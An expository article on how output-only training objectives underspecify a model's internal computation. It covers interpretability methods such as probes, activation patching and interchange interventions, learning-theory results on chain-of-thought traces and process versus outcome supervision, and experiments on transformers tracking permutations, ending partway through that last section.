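# How training targets underspecify a model's internal computation, and what intermediate targets change

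## What a training target fixes and what it leaves open

Underspecification in machine learning means that several different solutions satisfy a training objective equally well. It arises because most training objectives score only a model's outputs. When a network learns to add numbers, for example, the objective scores its sums but not its mechanism, the sequence of internal computations that turns the input into the sum. Designers often have a particular mechanism in mind, such as adding column by column and carrying digits, but right answers alone do not establish that training has produced it. Researchers have tried to address this by adding targets for intermediate quantities, with mixed results.

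Most of the models at issue are sequence models. They read a string of tokens (pieces of words, digits, moves in a game) and give a probability to every token that might come next. The usual design, the transformer, works in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers held at each position into a new list, the hidden activations, and a final step turns the last list into probabilities. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures error. For next-token prediction, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

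L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average, over the N positions of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A probability of 0.9 for the true token adds 0.11 to the sum, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. Gradient descent works out how each weight in the network affects this number, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

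The loss depends on the model only through the probabilities it outputs, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever their hidden activations. A target like this, which scores only the final answer or the next observation, is a coarse target. Training on only inputs and final answers is called end-to-end training.

### Three problems that look alike

A model trained on a coarse target can miss the intended mechanism in three ways. The first is *disagreement on new inputs*, where two solutions agree on the training data but give different answers elsewhere. The second is *difference inside only*, where they agree on every possible input but compute their answers differently. The third is *failure of search*, where the network is large enough to represent a good solution but gradient descent doesn't find it.

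A training target underspecifies a model's computation when different solutions achieve the same loss. Those solutions may disagree on new inputs, or they may differ only internally. In a search failure, the good solution has a lower loss than the one the network has learned, but training gets stuck before reaching it, as happens when small transformers are trained end to end on multi-digit multiplication. An intermediate target may affect any of these three problems. It can favor one of several solutions that the original loss ranks equally, or it can help training reach a solution it couldn't reach before. Accuracy on new inputs can rise in both cases, so the rise does little to show which one occurred.

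Statisticians knew about disagreement on new inputs long before large neural networks. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe one incident differently. If an analyst wants the best linear equation that uses five out of thirty variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error, yet they imply that different variables are important. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, states that an analyst in this position cannot determine which model generated the data.

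D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applied the point to deep learning. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not the separate values of β and D. An illness with β = 0.6 and D = 2 grows at 0.1 a day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But the model predicts that, at the peak, about 1.5% of the population will be infected with the short illness, compared with about 30% for the long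 one. The pair of values a training run returns depends on where the optimisation starts.

D'Amour and colleagues then retrained full-size networks, changing only the random seed. Fifty image classifiers of one design scored about 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. They also produced 100 predictors of sentence similarity from retrained copies of the language model BERT. Accuracy ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between a predictor's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

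Underspecification differs from cases where the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, a classifier of skin lesions may rely on the surgical ink that doctors leave around suspicious spots. The ink predicts the diagnosis in the training images, so relying on it lowers the loss. An intermediate target that discouraged this shortcut would conflict with the main loss, whereas under underspecification an intermediate target need not reduce accuracy.

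When several solutions fit the training data equally well, inductive bias determines which one a training run reaches. Inductive bias is the tendency of a model and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others. One source is the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast stock volatility, varying the optimiser but keeping the starting weights and data order the same. The networks' error magnitudes differed by less than 0.7% of the typical forecast error, but their predictions differed from one another by 5 to 17% of that error.

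### XOR computed in two ways

Two procedures can differ internally and still give the same output for every input. XOR, or "exclusive or", is a simple example. It takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One procedure computes "a or b" and "a and b", then returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a and not b" and "b and not a", then returns 1 if either is true.

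| a | b | a or b | a and b | Answer: one or the other, but not both | a without b | b without a | Answer: either one without the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two answer columns are identical, but the intermediate columns differ. On the input (1, 1), one procedure holds two ones and the other holds two zeros. There are only four inputs, so more data cannot separate the procedures, and a loss on the answer is the same for both throughout training. The target also leaves the procedure open in larger networks. For example, transformers that learn to track permutations use different algorithms in different runs.

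Unlike XOR, a language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. Two models that seem to differ only internally may therefore also give different outputs on inputs nobody has tried yet. This is one practical reason to care about mechanisms even when models get the same score on every test.

### Kinds of intermediate target

An intermediate target is an extra training target for a quantity that the intended computation produces between the input and the final answer. If the designer of an XOR network wants it to compute the answer as "a or b, but not both", the intermediate quantities are "a or b" and "a and b". Researchers train on such quantities in four main ways.

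- A written step. The model must output the two values before it outputs the answer. The written sequence of intermediate results is a step trace, also known as a chain of thought.
- An extra prediction head on hidden activations. A head is a small output layer. It predicts the two values from the activations of some hidden layer, and its error, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, joins the main loss: L = L(answer) + λ · L(intermediate values).
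- A preliminary training task. The network first learns "or" and "and" as tasks in their own right, and training on XOR starts from the weights that result.
- A reward per step. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and receives a score, the grader can score every step of a solution (process supervision) or the final answer only (outcome supervision).

Written steps and per-step rewards directly constrain the text a model produces, while a head constrains what one layer contains. Neither guarantees that the answer depends on the intermediate quantity. For example, an XOR network could hold "a and b" in one neuron, satisfy the head perfectly, and compute its answer from "a without b" and "b without a" in two others. To rule this out, a designer also has to restrict how the output is computed from the hidden layer. Madsen and colleagues partly do this in a language model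 with eight billion parameters. They train it to predict labels from a library of over 33,000 human-readable concepts, and they build the output layer so that the concepts contribute directly to each prediction. A preliminary task drops out of the loss once the main training begins. It changes where gradient descent starts, so it is a natural remedy for failure of search but a weaker guarantee about where training ends up.

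### Probes, patching and interchange interventions

Researchers have to look inside the trained model to find out whether an intermediate target has changed its mechanism. The simplest tool is a probe, a small predictor trained to predict a quantity from the model's hidden activations while the model's weights stay fixed.

In the XOR example, suppose a layer holds only two numbers, "a or b" and "a and b". No probe can recover "a without b" from them, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair, so a failed probe would be informative. But if the layer also passes a and b along unchanged, as a transformer's layers can, even a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can read all four intermediate values, whichever procedure the network follows. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

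A probe's success does not always show that training put the information there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a comparison between probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT and probes that did so using 100 copies of the same network with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer.

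Activation patching goes further by testing causes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model: a clean run on the original input, a corrupt run on an altered input that lacks the relevant signal, and a patched run that repeats one of these but gives one component its activation from the other. The component is necessary for the behaviour if its corrupt activation removes the behaviour from the clean run, and sufficient if its clean activation restores the behaviour in the corrupt run.

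The effect of changing a neuron's value depends on the replacement value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined twelve neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But giving the twelve neurons the values they take on other capital questions barely changed the lead, because each neuron's value is nearly the same from one question to the next. The model needs these neurons in some general way, but the experiment gives no evidence that they carry information about particular cities such as Paris or Stockholm.

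An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect is predicted by a proposed algorithm. The researcher proposes the algorithm and says which neurons hold each of its variables. The researcher then runs both the algorithm and the network on a base input and a source input, and in both replaces one variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. In the XOR example, take (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the value of "a and b". In the base run, "a or b" stays at 1, "a and b" changes from 0 to 1, and the answer changes from 1 to 0. If the same neurons held "b without a" instead, the swap would replace a 0 with a 0 and the answer would stay at 1. This one intervention therefore distinguishes two procedures that give the same output on every ordinary input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base–source pairs on which the algorithm and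 the network give the same output after the swap.

The hand-worked test succeeds because it fixes the variable's location beforehand. In practice, researchers search for the location, and the result depends heavily on which maps between activations and variables they allow. They commonly allow only linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with arbitrarily powerful maps, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, so a perfect score gives no information about which algorithm the network implements.

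### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly these tests underdetermine the mechanism when researchers apply them as intended, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its first case is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR perfectly.

They first listed every circuit in the network, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates so that every gate's value followed consistently from the gates before it, and they found about 536 readings per circuit on average. They then started from the algorithm instead, taking two candidate formulas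 for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate values with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. They found 159 matches, including some for each formula.

One circuit that they list in full, from another XOR network, shows where the surplus comes from. A neuron in its first hidden layer has a high activation on (0, 0), a middling one when a single input is on, and a low one on (1, 1). If the analyst sets a low threshold for counting an activation as 1, the neuron computes "not both". With a high threshold, it computes "neither". Each choice extends to a consistent account of the whole circuit, and the neuron is "not both" in twelve of the 24 listed accounts and "neither" in the other twelve. Other accounts differ far less. Two disagree only about whether the last gate uses both of its inputs or ignores one. The headline counts therefore overstate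 the number of substantially different algorithms, though the two readings of the first neuron do conflict.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, with a clear decline up to four gates and no significant change beyond. This suggests that extra targets may help narrow down the possible readings, but the added gates were further outputs alongside the original one, not intermediate steps towards it.

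Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ from large ones, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should go away with scale. They also tested a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments. Yavuz found something similar in pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters, using questions that needed two steps of recall. The answer to one question was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, with the main character, Simba, as the intermediate step. On 28 questions, patching twelve neurons with activations from an easier question made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. On 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons was enough to change the preference.

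Researchers disagree about whether different circuits are different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections specific to one condition also helped in the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They argue that the underlying mechanism is the same and that the search procedure picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of equivalent circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits could not substitute for one another. The findings may differ because the studies varied different things.

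A claim about "the" mechanism of a model is incomplete without its criteria: which variables, candidate locations, and interventions are allowed, and what score counts as a pass. These criteria also matter when testing intermediate targets. Suppose a researcher trains a network with a target for "a and b" and then finds "a and b" inside it. If an equally free search would have found the same variable in a network trained end to end, the discovery is no evidence that the target had any effect. Testing for an effect therefore requires running the same search on both networks.

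Some questions about a mechanism still have firm answers under these conditions. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) calls a question about a mechanism identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. By that standard, Méloux and colleagues' tests do not identify which of the two formulas their XOR network follows, but they do identify that its output depends on both a and b, since every explanation that passed the tests includes that dependence.

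## Mathematical results on learning with intermediate steps

Learning theorists have proved that intermediate steps can help in two ways. Steps can expose wrong solutions sooner, so a learner needs fewer examples to choose among the solutions that fit the data. They can also give gradient descent a direction to follow where the final answer gives almost none. Some tasks show only one of these effects.

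### How many examples a step trace saves

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) models learning as choosing a hypothesis from a class H, the set of hypotheses the learner considers. Each hypothesis maps an input to an answer and a step trace, and one of them, h*, produced the training data. The learner sees m randomly drawn inputs, each with the answer and trace that h* gives for it, and returns any hypothesis in H that reproduces all of these answers and traces. Training scores both the answer and the trace, but testing scores only the answer, so a wrong trace with a right answer does not count as a test error.

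This mismatch makes the benefit of traces awkward to prove. A hypothesis that gets both parts right certainly gets the answer right, so one could simply bound the combined error. For a finite class, however, that gives the same number of examples as training on answers alone. Altabaa and colleagues instead measure how quickly traces expose the hypotheses whose answers are wrong. For a single rival h, they define

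I(h*, h) = −ln P[h gives the same answer and the same trace as h*],

where P is the probability over random inputs. The CoT information I(ε), short for chain-of-thought information, is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among all hypotheses whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It describes the bad hypothesis that is hardest to catch.

The number of examples follows in a few lines. A rival that matches h* on a fraction p of inputs survives m independent examples with probability pᵐ. By the definition, p = e^(−I(h*, h)), so every bad hypothesis survives with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)). To keep this below a chosen failure probability δ, it is enough that

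m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε).

With that many examples, every hypothesis that reproduces the training data has an answer error of at most ε, except with probability δ.

For a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses (about a million), with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 13.86 + 3.00 = 16.86. If the trace adds no information, the bad hypothesis that is hardest to rule out matches h* on about 99% of inputs, so I is about 0.01 and the learner needs about 1,690 examples. If that hypothesis still gives a wrong answer on only 1% of inputs, but its answer and trace both match h* on just 37% of all inputs, then I = 1. In that case 17 examples are enough, provided no other bad hypothesis is harder to rule out.

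I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so in this setting a trace cannot increase the number of examples needed. The trace does not reduce that number when the class contains every combination of an answer rule with a trace rule, because the right trace rule can then be paired with a wrong answer rule. If each hypothesis instead has its own distinctive trace on every input, I(ε) is infinite and one example identifies the correct hypothesis. If the trace consists of T further independent answers from the same function, one example with a trace provides about as much information as T examples without one. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that with fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, there is a probability of at least δ that some hypothesis with an error of at least ε still matches everything the learner has seen.

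The guarantee that traces do no harm depends on the assumption that some hypothesis in the class produced both the answers and the traces. Altabaa and colleagues give an example where the guarantee fails. Suppose one hypothesis in the class gets every answer right, but none reproduces any of the training traces. Every hypothesis then has a combined error of 100%, so a learner that minimises this error cannot distinguish the hypothesis with the right answers, which training on answers alone would have found. A similar mismatch could arise when people write out steps that a model cannot carry out.

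### Simulations on automata and threshold rules

Altabaa and colleagues checked the theory on two classes small enough to search completely. The first was finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between states according to a table. The answer is whether the machine ends in a particular state, and the trace is the list of states it passes through. For strings of ten symbols, the CoT information was about 600 times the smallest answer error that a wrong automaton could have, so the theory predicts that learning with traces takes about 600 times fewer examples. In the simulated learning runs, traces reduced the number of examples by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

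The saving is large because a wrong entry in the table may rarely change the final answer, but it usually shows up in the trace as soon as a string reaches it. Longer strings reach more of the table, and the predicted saving grew quickly with their length. Giving the learner only the first part of each state sequence provided most of the benefit.

The second class used a rule with eight weights, each −1, 0 or 1. The rule computes a weighted sum of the last eight bits of a sequence, appends a 1 if the sum is at least zero and a 0 otherwise, and repeats this 16 times. The appended bits are the trace, and the last one is the answer. The CoT information was about 0.32, and the smallest possible answer error was about 0.05. The ratio of the two predicts a saving of about six times, and the simulations gave about five. The measure predicted both results well, but the value of a trace differed by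 a factor of about 100 between the two toy problems, so there is no typical benefit of training on steps that one could assume for a new task.

The learner in these simulations, which was not a neural network, listed every hypothesis that fitted the examples and picked one at random, so it could not get stuck searching for a solution. The savings therefore come entirely from narrowing the choice among solutions that fit equally well.

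### Parity, where the difficulty lies in the search

The parity task extends XOR to many bits. The input has d bits, k of which belong to a secret set, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1. The learner has to work out the secret set from examples.

By the measure above, this is easy. With 32 secret bits out of 64 there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets, but any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so I is ln 2 even without a trace. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 65 examples. A trace of partial results does not lower this number, because on half of all inputs, a set that replaces one secret bit with a different bit at the same place in the calculation still matches both the whole trace and the answer. There is also no general computational obstacle to finding the set, since Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear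 equations, finds it quickly.

Gradient descent on the final answer nevertheless fails. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyse why, using a tree of partial parities. The idea is easiest to see in a small case. Write each bit as +1 (for 0) or −1 (for 1), so that XOR becomes multiplication. Let the input have eight bits, with x₁, x₃, x₆ and x₈ secret. The tree is

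x₉ = x₁·x₃,  x₁₀ = x₆·x₈,  x₁₁ = x₉·x₁₀,

and x₁₁ is the answer. Gradient descent can make progress when something that the network can easily compute is correlated with the target. The table gives these correlations, averaged over all 256 inputs.

| Product of input bits | Correlation with the answer, x₁₁ | Correlation with the partial parity x₉ |
|---|---|---|
| Any single bit | 0 | 0 |
| x₁·x₃ | 0 | 1 |
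| Any of the other 27 pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Any three bits | 0 | 0 |
| x₁·x₃·x₆·x₈ | 1 | 0 |

A learner that has found three of the four secret bits gets no more feedback from the final answer than one that has found none, so it has to find all four at once. The gradient depends slightly on which set is secret, but its variance across the N possible sets is at most F²/N, where F bounds the gradient of the network's output. When N is 1.8 × 10¹⁸, a tiny amount of numerical noise hides the difference.

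Partial parities split the problem into several small ones. To predict x₉, the network only has to find, among 28 pairs, the one whose product equals x₉ on every input. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer then needs only one step of gradient descent. At the start, their network averages all earlier values with equal weight and passes the average through a fixed curve that can turn the average of two values into their product. The curve is roughly quadratic near its starting point, so the output contains the products of all pairs. Summed over n examples, the right pair contributes n to the gradient, while a wrong pair contributes only about √n because its matches and mismatches nearly cancel. With somewhat more than d² examples, the right pair's contribution is clearly the largest at every node of the tree, and one large step moves the network's attention to that pair.

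Kim and Suzuki's failure theorem is strongest when the number of examples is exponential in d. In that case, any method that uses a polynomial number of approximate gradients does hardly better than always outputting 0. The guarantee is much weaker with a polynomial number of examples. With about d^(11+c) examples, where c is a positive constant, training on the final answer needs more than roughly d^(c/4) gradient steps, while training with partial parities needs one. The theorem also allows the worst possible noise in the gradients, and it assumes that the model processes each example separately, which excludes methods like Gaussian elimination.

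Kim and Suzuki's experiments show a clearer gap. They trained several versions of the network on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits. With 32 secret bits, the version trained only on the final answer soon settled on outputs near zero and never improved. A second version had targets for every partial parity but computed each one from its own earlier outputs. Its error on the partial parities fell, but its final answer was no better than the first version's, because the top of the tree depends on every level below it being right. Two other versions solved the task, one by receiving the correct earlier values at each step during training (a technique called teacher forcing), and the other by using a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones carried information. The network therefore needed reliable inputs to each step during training as well as intermediate targets.

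### Counting examples instead of gradient steps

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*. They prove that a one-layer transformer can represent parity without writing any steps, so the network is large enough. They also show that learning parity without steps requires a number of examples exponential in k, provided that training makes a fixed number of passes over the data and has limited memory. The memory limit matters because a learner must retain information about many examples to infer the secret set. With steps, the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

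The trace adds the secret bits modulo 2, one at a time. If the secret bits are the first, second and fourth, the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has the trace 0, 1 and the answer 0. Each value after the first depends only on the previous result and one input bit.

Experiments with standard transformers were consistent with the mathematical results. When Wen and colleagues increased the secret set from one bit to four on 30-bit inputs, the number of examples needed without intermediate steps grew exponentially. On 100-bit inputs with four or more secret bits, a small transformer without steps reached its limit on training examples without learning the set. With steps, it learned sets of 20 to 100 bits.

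The theorem leaves room for an important exception, which is training many times on the same small dataset. With 20-bit inputs, six secret bits and 10,000 examples, most of the transformers learned parity without steps over 1,000 passes, though five passes were enough with steps. More data could hurt, as when a four-layer transformer succeeded without steps on 50,000 examples but failed on a million. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests that this happens because different parities are slightly correlated by chance in a small sample, which may give gradient descent a usable signal. These correlations shrink as the sample grows. Networks can therefore learn parity from final answers alone, but in these experiments it took far more computation and depended on the size of the dataset.

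Intermediate targets help with parity by making a good solution reachable through training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) prove that simplified transformers can still compute parity after training has gradually removed the written steps. But someone has to know the secret set to write down the partial parities, so the theorems only show how to teach a network a procedure that its designers already know.

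### When rewards for outcomes are nearly as good

In reinforcement learning, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a certain condition, feedback on each step has only a small advantage over a single score at the end. Common sense suggests a larger advantage, because a single score does not show which step was responsible for it.

The setting is a process of T steps. At each step the learner is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is one complete run. The learner has a fixed set of n trajectories that an earlier policy produced. Under process supervision the data include the reward for every step, and under outcome supervision they include only each trajectory's total reward.

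The condition is that the old policy must have tried everything the new policy does reasonably often. For each state and action, divide the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action by the same probability for the old policy. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient C. Jia and colleagues show that a learner who sees only the sums can estimate the value of a policy with an error of at most about

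T^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|R|/δ) / n),

where R is a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The method is simple. On half of the data, the learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. It uses these to label the steps in the other half, then runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. Compared with having the true step rewards, the cost is at most a polynomial factor in T.

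It seems that this should fail, because errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel. An early step may get too much credit and a later one too little, while the total stays right. The proof shows why such errors do little damage. Suppose that two routes lead to the same state and two routes lead on from it. Call the errors before the state a₁ and a₂, and those after it b₁ and b₂. What happens after the state does not depend on how the learner got there, so the data contain all four combinations. If the totals are right for all of them, then

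a₁ + b₁ ≈ a₁ + b₂ ≈ a₂ + b₁ ≈ a₂ + b₂ ≈ 0,

which forces a₁ ≈ a₂ and b₁ ≈ b₂. The errors still cancel when a new policy joins the pieces in a new way. States that the old policy seldom visited can break the pattern, but the new policy visits them at most C times as often.

The estimated step rewards may still be wrong. If the estimates are 0.3 too high for every step into a state and 0.3 too low for every step out of it, the total for each path is still correct. Outcome supervision can therefore be enough to find a good policy without determining the true reward for each step.

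Coverage of states is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole trajectories. For example, a task might have 20 steps, with two possible states and two actions at each, where the action determines the next state. The old policy acts at random, and the new one always follows the same trajectory. At each step after the first, the old policy matches the new one's state and action a quarter of the time, so C is 4. But it produces the whole trajectory only once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million.

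This advantage disappears for a language model that writes one token at a time. The state is normally all the text so far, so a model can reach the last state only by writing exactly that text. In the example, C then rises from 4 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states reduces to coverage of trajectories in this case. They also suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms and not from a basic statistical difficulty, but their theorem gives this suggestion little support for models trained token by token.

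*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that the dependence on whole sequences can be unavoidable. It considers an algorithm that searches through strings of bits, receives scores only for complete strings, and cannot estimate how promising a partial string is. The number of scores the algorithm needs must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient for whole strings. If that coefficient is a million, then for some choice of the rewarded strings, 25,000 scores give the algorithm at most a one-in-four chance of finding one.

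### Collecting data while learning

Jia and colleagues' theorem also requires a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data as it learns. Its algorithm learns from outcomes alone. The number of trajectories it needs is proportional to T³/ε² and to a related coefficient, which is small when one well-chosen dataset could cover every policy under consideration. The algorithm has to estimate rewards and plan its exploration together. If it fits the step rewards first and explores afterwards, the order that works for a fixed dataset, it can get stuck where its own actions produce no useful data, and in the worst case it never recovers.

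Learning from only the total reward can take exponentially more rounds than learning from a reward for each step. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the learner knows in advance how actions lead to states, and the reward depends on d unknown numbers. With a reward for each step, known algorithms need about d²/ε² rounds. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in d. Learning from the total can therefore be hard even when the chain of steps is short.

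When nobody can supply step rewards, developers often estimate them from outcomes by having a model finish the task many times from a given point. The estimate can be the Q-value, which is the expected future reward after an action, or the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the expected future reward from the same state before the action. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding each step by its exact advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, but rewarding it by its Q-value can make a different policy look best. This happens because the Q-value of every earlier step includes the same late reward, so adding up the Q-values counts that reward many times. In their counterexample, the policy chosen using Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

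These results also assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so both kinds of feedback measure the same objective. A grader who marks down a faulty step in a solution with the right answer may be applying a different objective. The theorem does not imply that outcome supervision would discourage such steps, since a score based only on the answer is the same for a right answer reached with or without a faulty step.

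### What stays open between the steps

These guarantees, whether they count examples, gradient steps or rewards, concern what a model outputs or does. If two models give the same answer and the same trace on every input, the probability in Altabaa and colleagues' definition is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so no number of examples can distinguish them. Per-step rewards cannot distinguish them either if the grader sees only the written steps. CoT information also compares h* only with hypotheses whose answers are wrong, so it would not increase merely because a trace perfectly distinguished the two XOR procedures, which both give the right answers.

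Wen and colleagues prove that, after training, their simplified transformer attends almost entirely to the correct secret bit at each step. But they prove this by following gradient descent from a particular starting point in that network, so the result does not hold for every network that produces the same answers and traces.

The same problem recurs on a smaller scale at each node of the parity tree. Each partial parity is an XOR of two values, and even a trace that lists every partial parity doesn't determine which of the two XOR procedures the model uses to compute them. Kim and Suzuki's network avoids this ambiguity only because they built the multiplication into it by hand.

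## Training runs that reach the same loss by different algorithms

When training labels only some steps of a computation, the model can get from one labelled step to the next in different ways. Repeated training runs show that this freedom matters in practice in small models, where researchers can list the plausible algorithms in advance. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to keep track of objects through 100 rearrangements. The models learned two different algorithms, sometimes in runs that differed only in the order of the training data.

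### Three ways to follow four permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. The model reads a sequence of permutations and predicts, at every position, the arrangement that results from all the permutations so far. This arrangement is called the running product, or state. The S3 version of the task uses three objects, which have six permutations, and the S5 version uses five, which have 120. Many other state-tracking problems, such as simulating a finite automaton, reduce to the S5 version.

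Suppose that three objects start in the order ABC and the model reads four instructions:

1. Swap the first two objects.
2. Swap the last two objects.
3. Swap the first two objects.
4. Move the first object to the end.

The *sequential algorithm* follows the instructions one at a time. The order changes from ABC to BAC, then BCA, then CBA, and back to BAC. A transformer that worked this way would apply one more permutation in each layer.

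The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring instructions before applying them to the objects. Instructions 1 and 2 together amount to "move the first object to the end", and instructions 3 and 4 amount to "swap the last two objects". Applying these two combined instructions to ABC gives BCA and then BAC. This works because grouping does not change a product of permutations: a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). Each layer doubles the number of permutations in a group, so seven layers can cover 100 permutations, while the sequential algorithm needs 99 layers.

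The *parity-associative algorithm* first finds the parity of the final arrangement. Any permutation is a series of swaps of two objects, and its parity is odd or even according to the number of swaps. The first three instructions take one swap each and the fourth takes two, so the total is five and the final arrangement is odd. Only three of the six arrangements of ABC are odd (BAC, ACB and CBA), so parity rules out half the possible answers. This step is a shortcut because a transformer can find the parity of a long sequence in a fixed number of layers. An associative procedure then picks out BAC from the remaining three.

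Li and colleagues also considered a fully parallel algorithm, which computes the whole state in a number of layers that does not grow with the length of the sequence. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, but probably not for five.

### How patching and probing separate them

Li and colleagues first predicted what activation patching and probing would show for each algorithm. For patching, they changed only the first permutation in the input, then put back the original activations at the first few positions of one layer and measured how much this restored the original answer.

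In the four-permutation example, restoring the first position is enough before any layer has run. After one layer of either the sequential or the associative algorithm, the product of the first two permutations is at the second position, where the next layer reads it, so restoring only the first position is no longer enough. The table shows how many positions, counted from the start, the researcher has to restore.

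| Layers completed | Sequential | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The same numbers give how many running products a probe should be able to read. After two layers, it should succeed at the first three positions under the sequential algorithm and at all four under the associative one. The two predictions barely differ for four permutations, but for 100 permutations the number of readable products grows by one per layer under the sequential algorithm and doubles with each layer under the associative one.

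The parity-associative algorithm leaves two further signs. A probe for parity should reach full accuracy in an early layer, while a probe for the state is still improving. Patching should also show a region of partial recovery. If the original and corrupted inputs have opposite parities, the last position already holds the wrong parity after the early layers, so restoring earlier positions from then on recovers the rest of the state but not its parity.

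### Two algorithms from one training set

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations, for both three and five objects, and kept a tenth of them for analysis. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and models of the GPT-2 family, some from pretrained weights and some from random ones.

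The models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Probing and patching always put a model in the same group. In parity-associative models on S3, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected when only the parity is available, because three states share each parity. These models also had attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that concentrated on odd permutations. One head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with a maximum of about 3% for any head in a comparable associative model.

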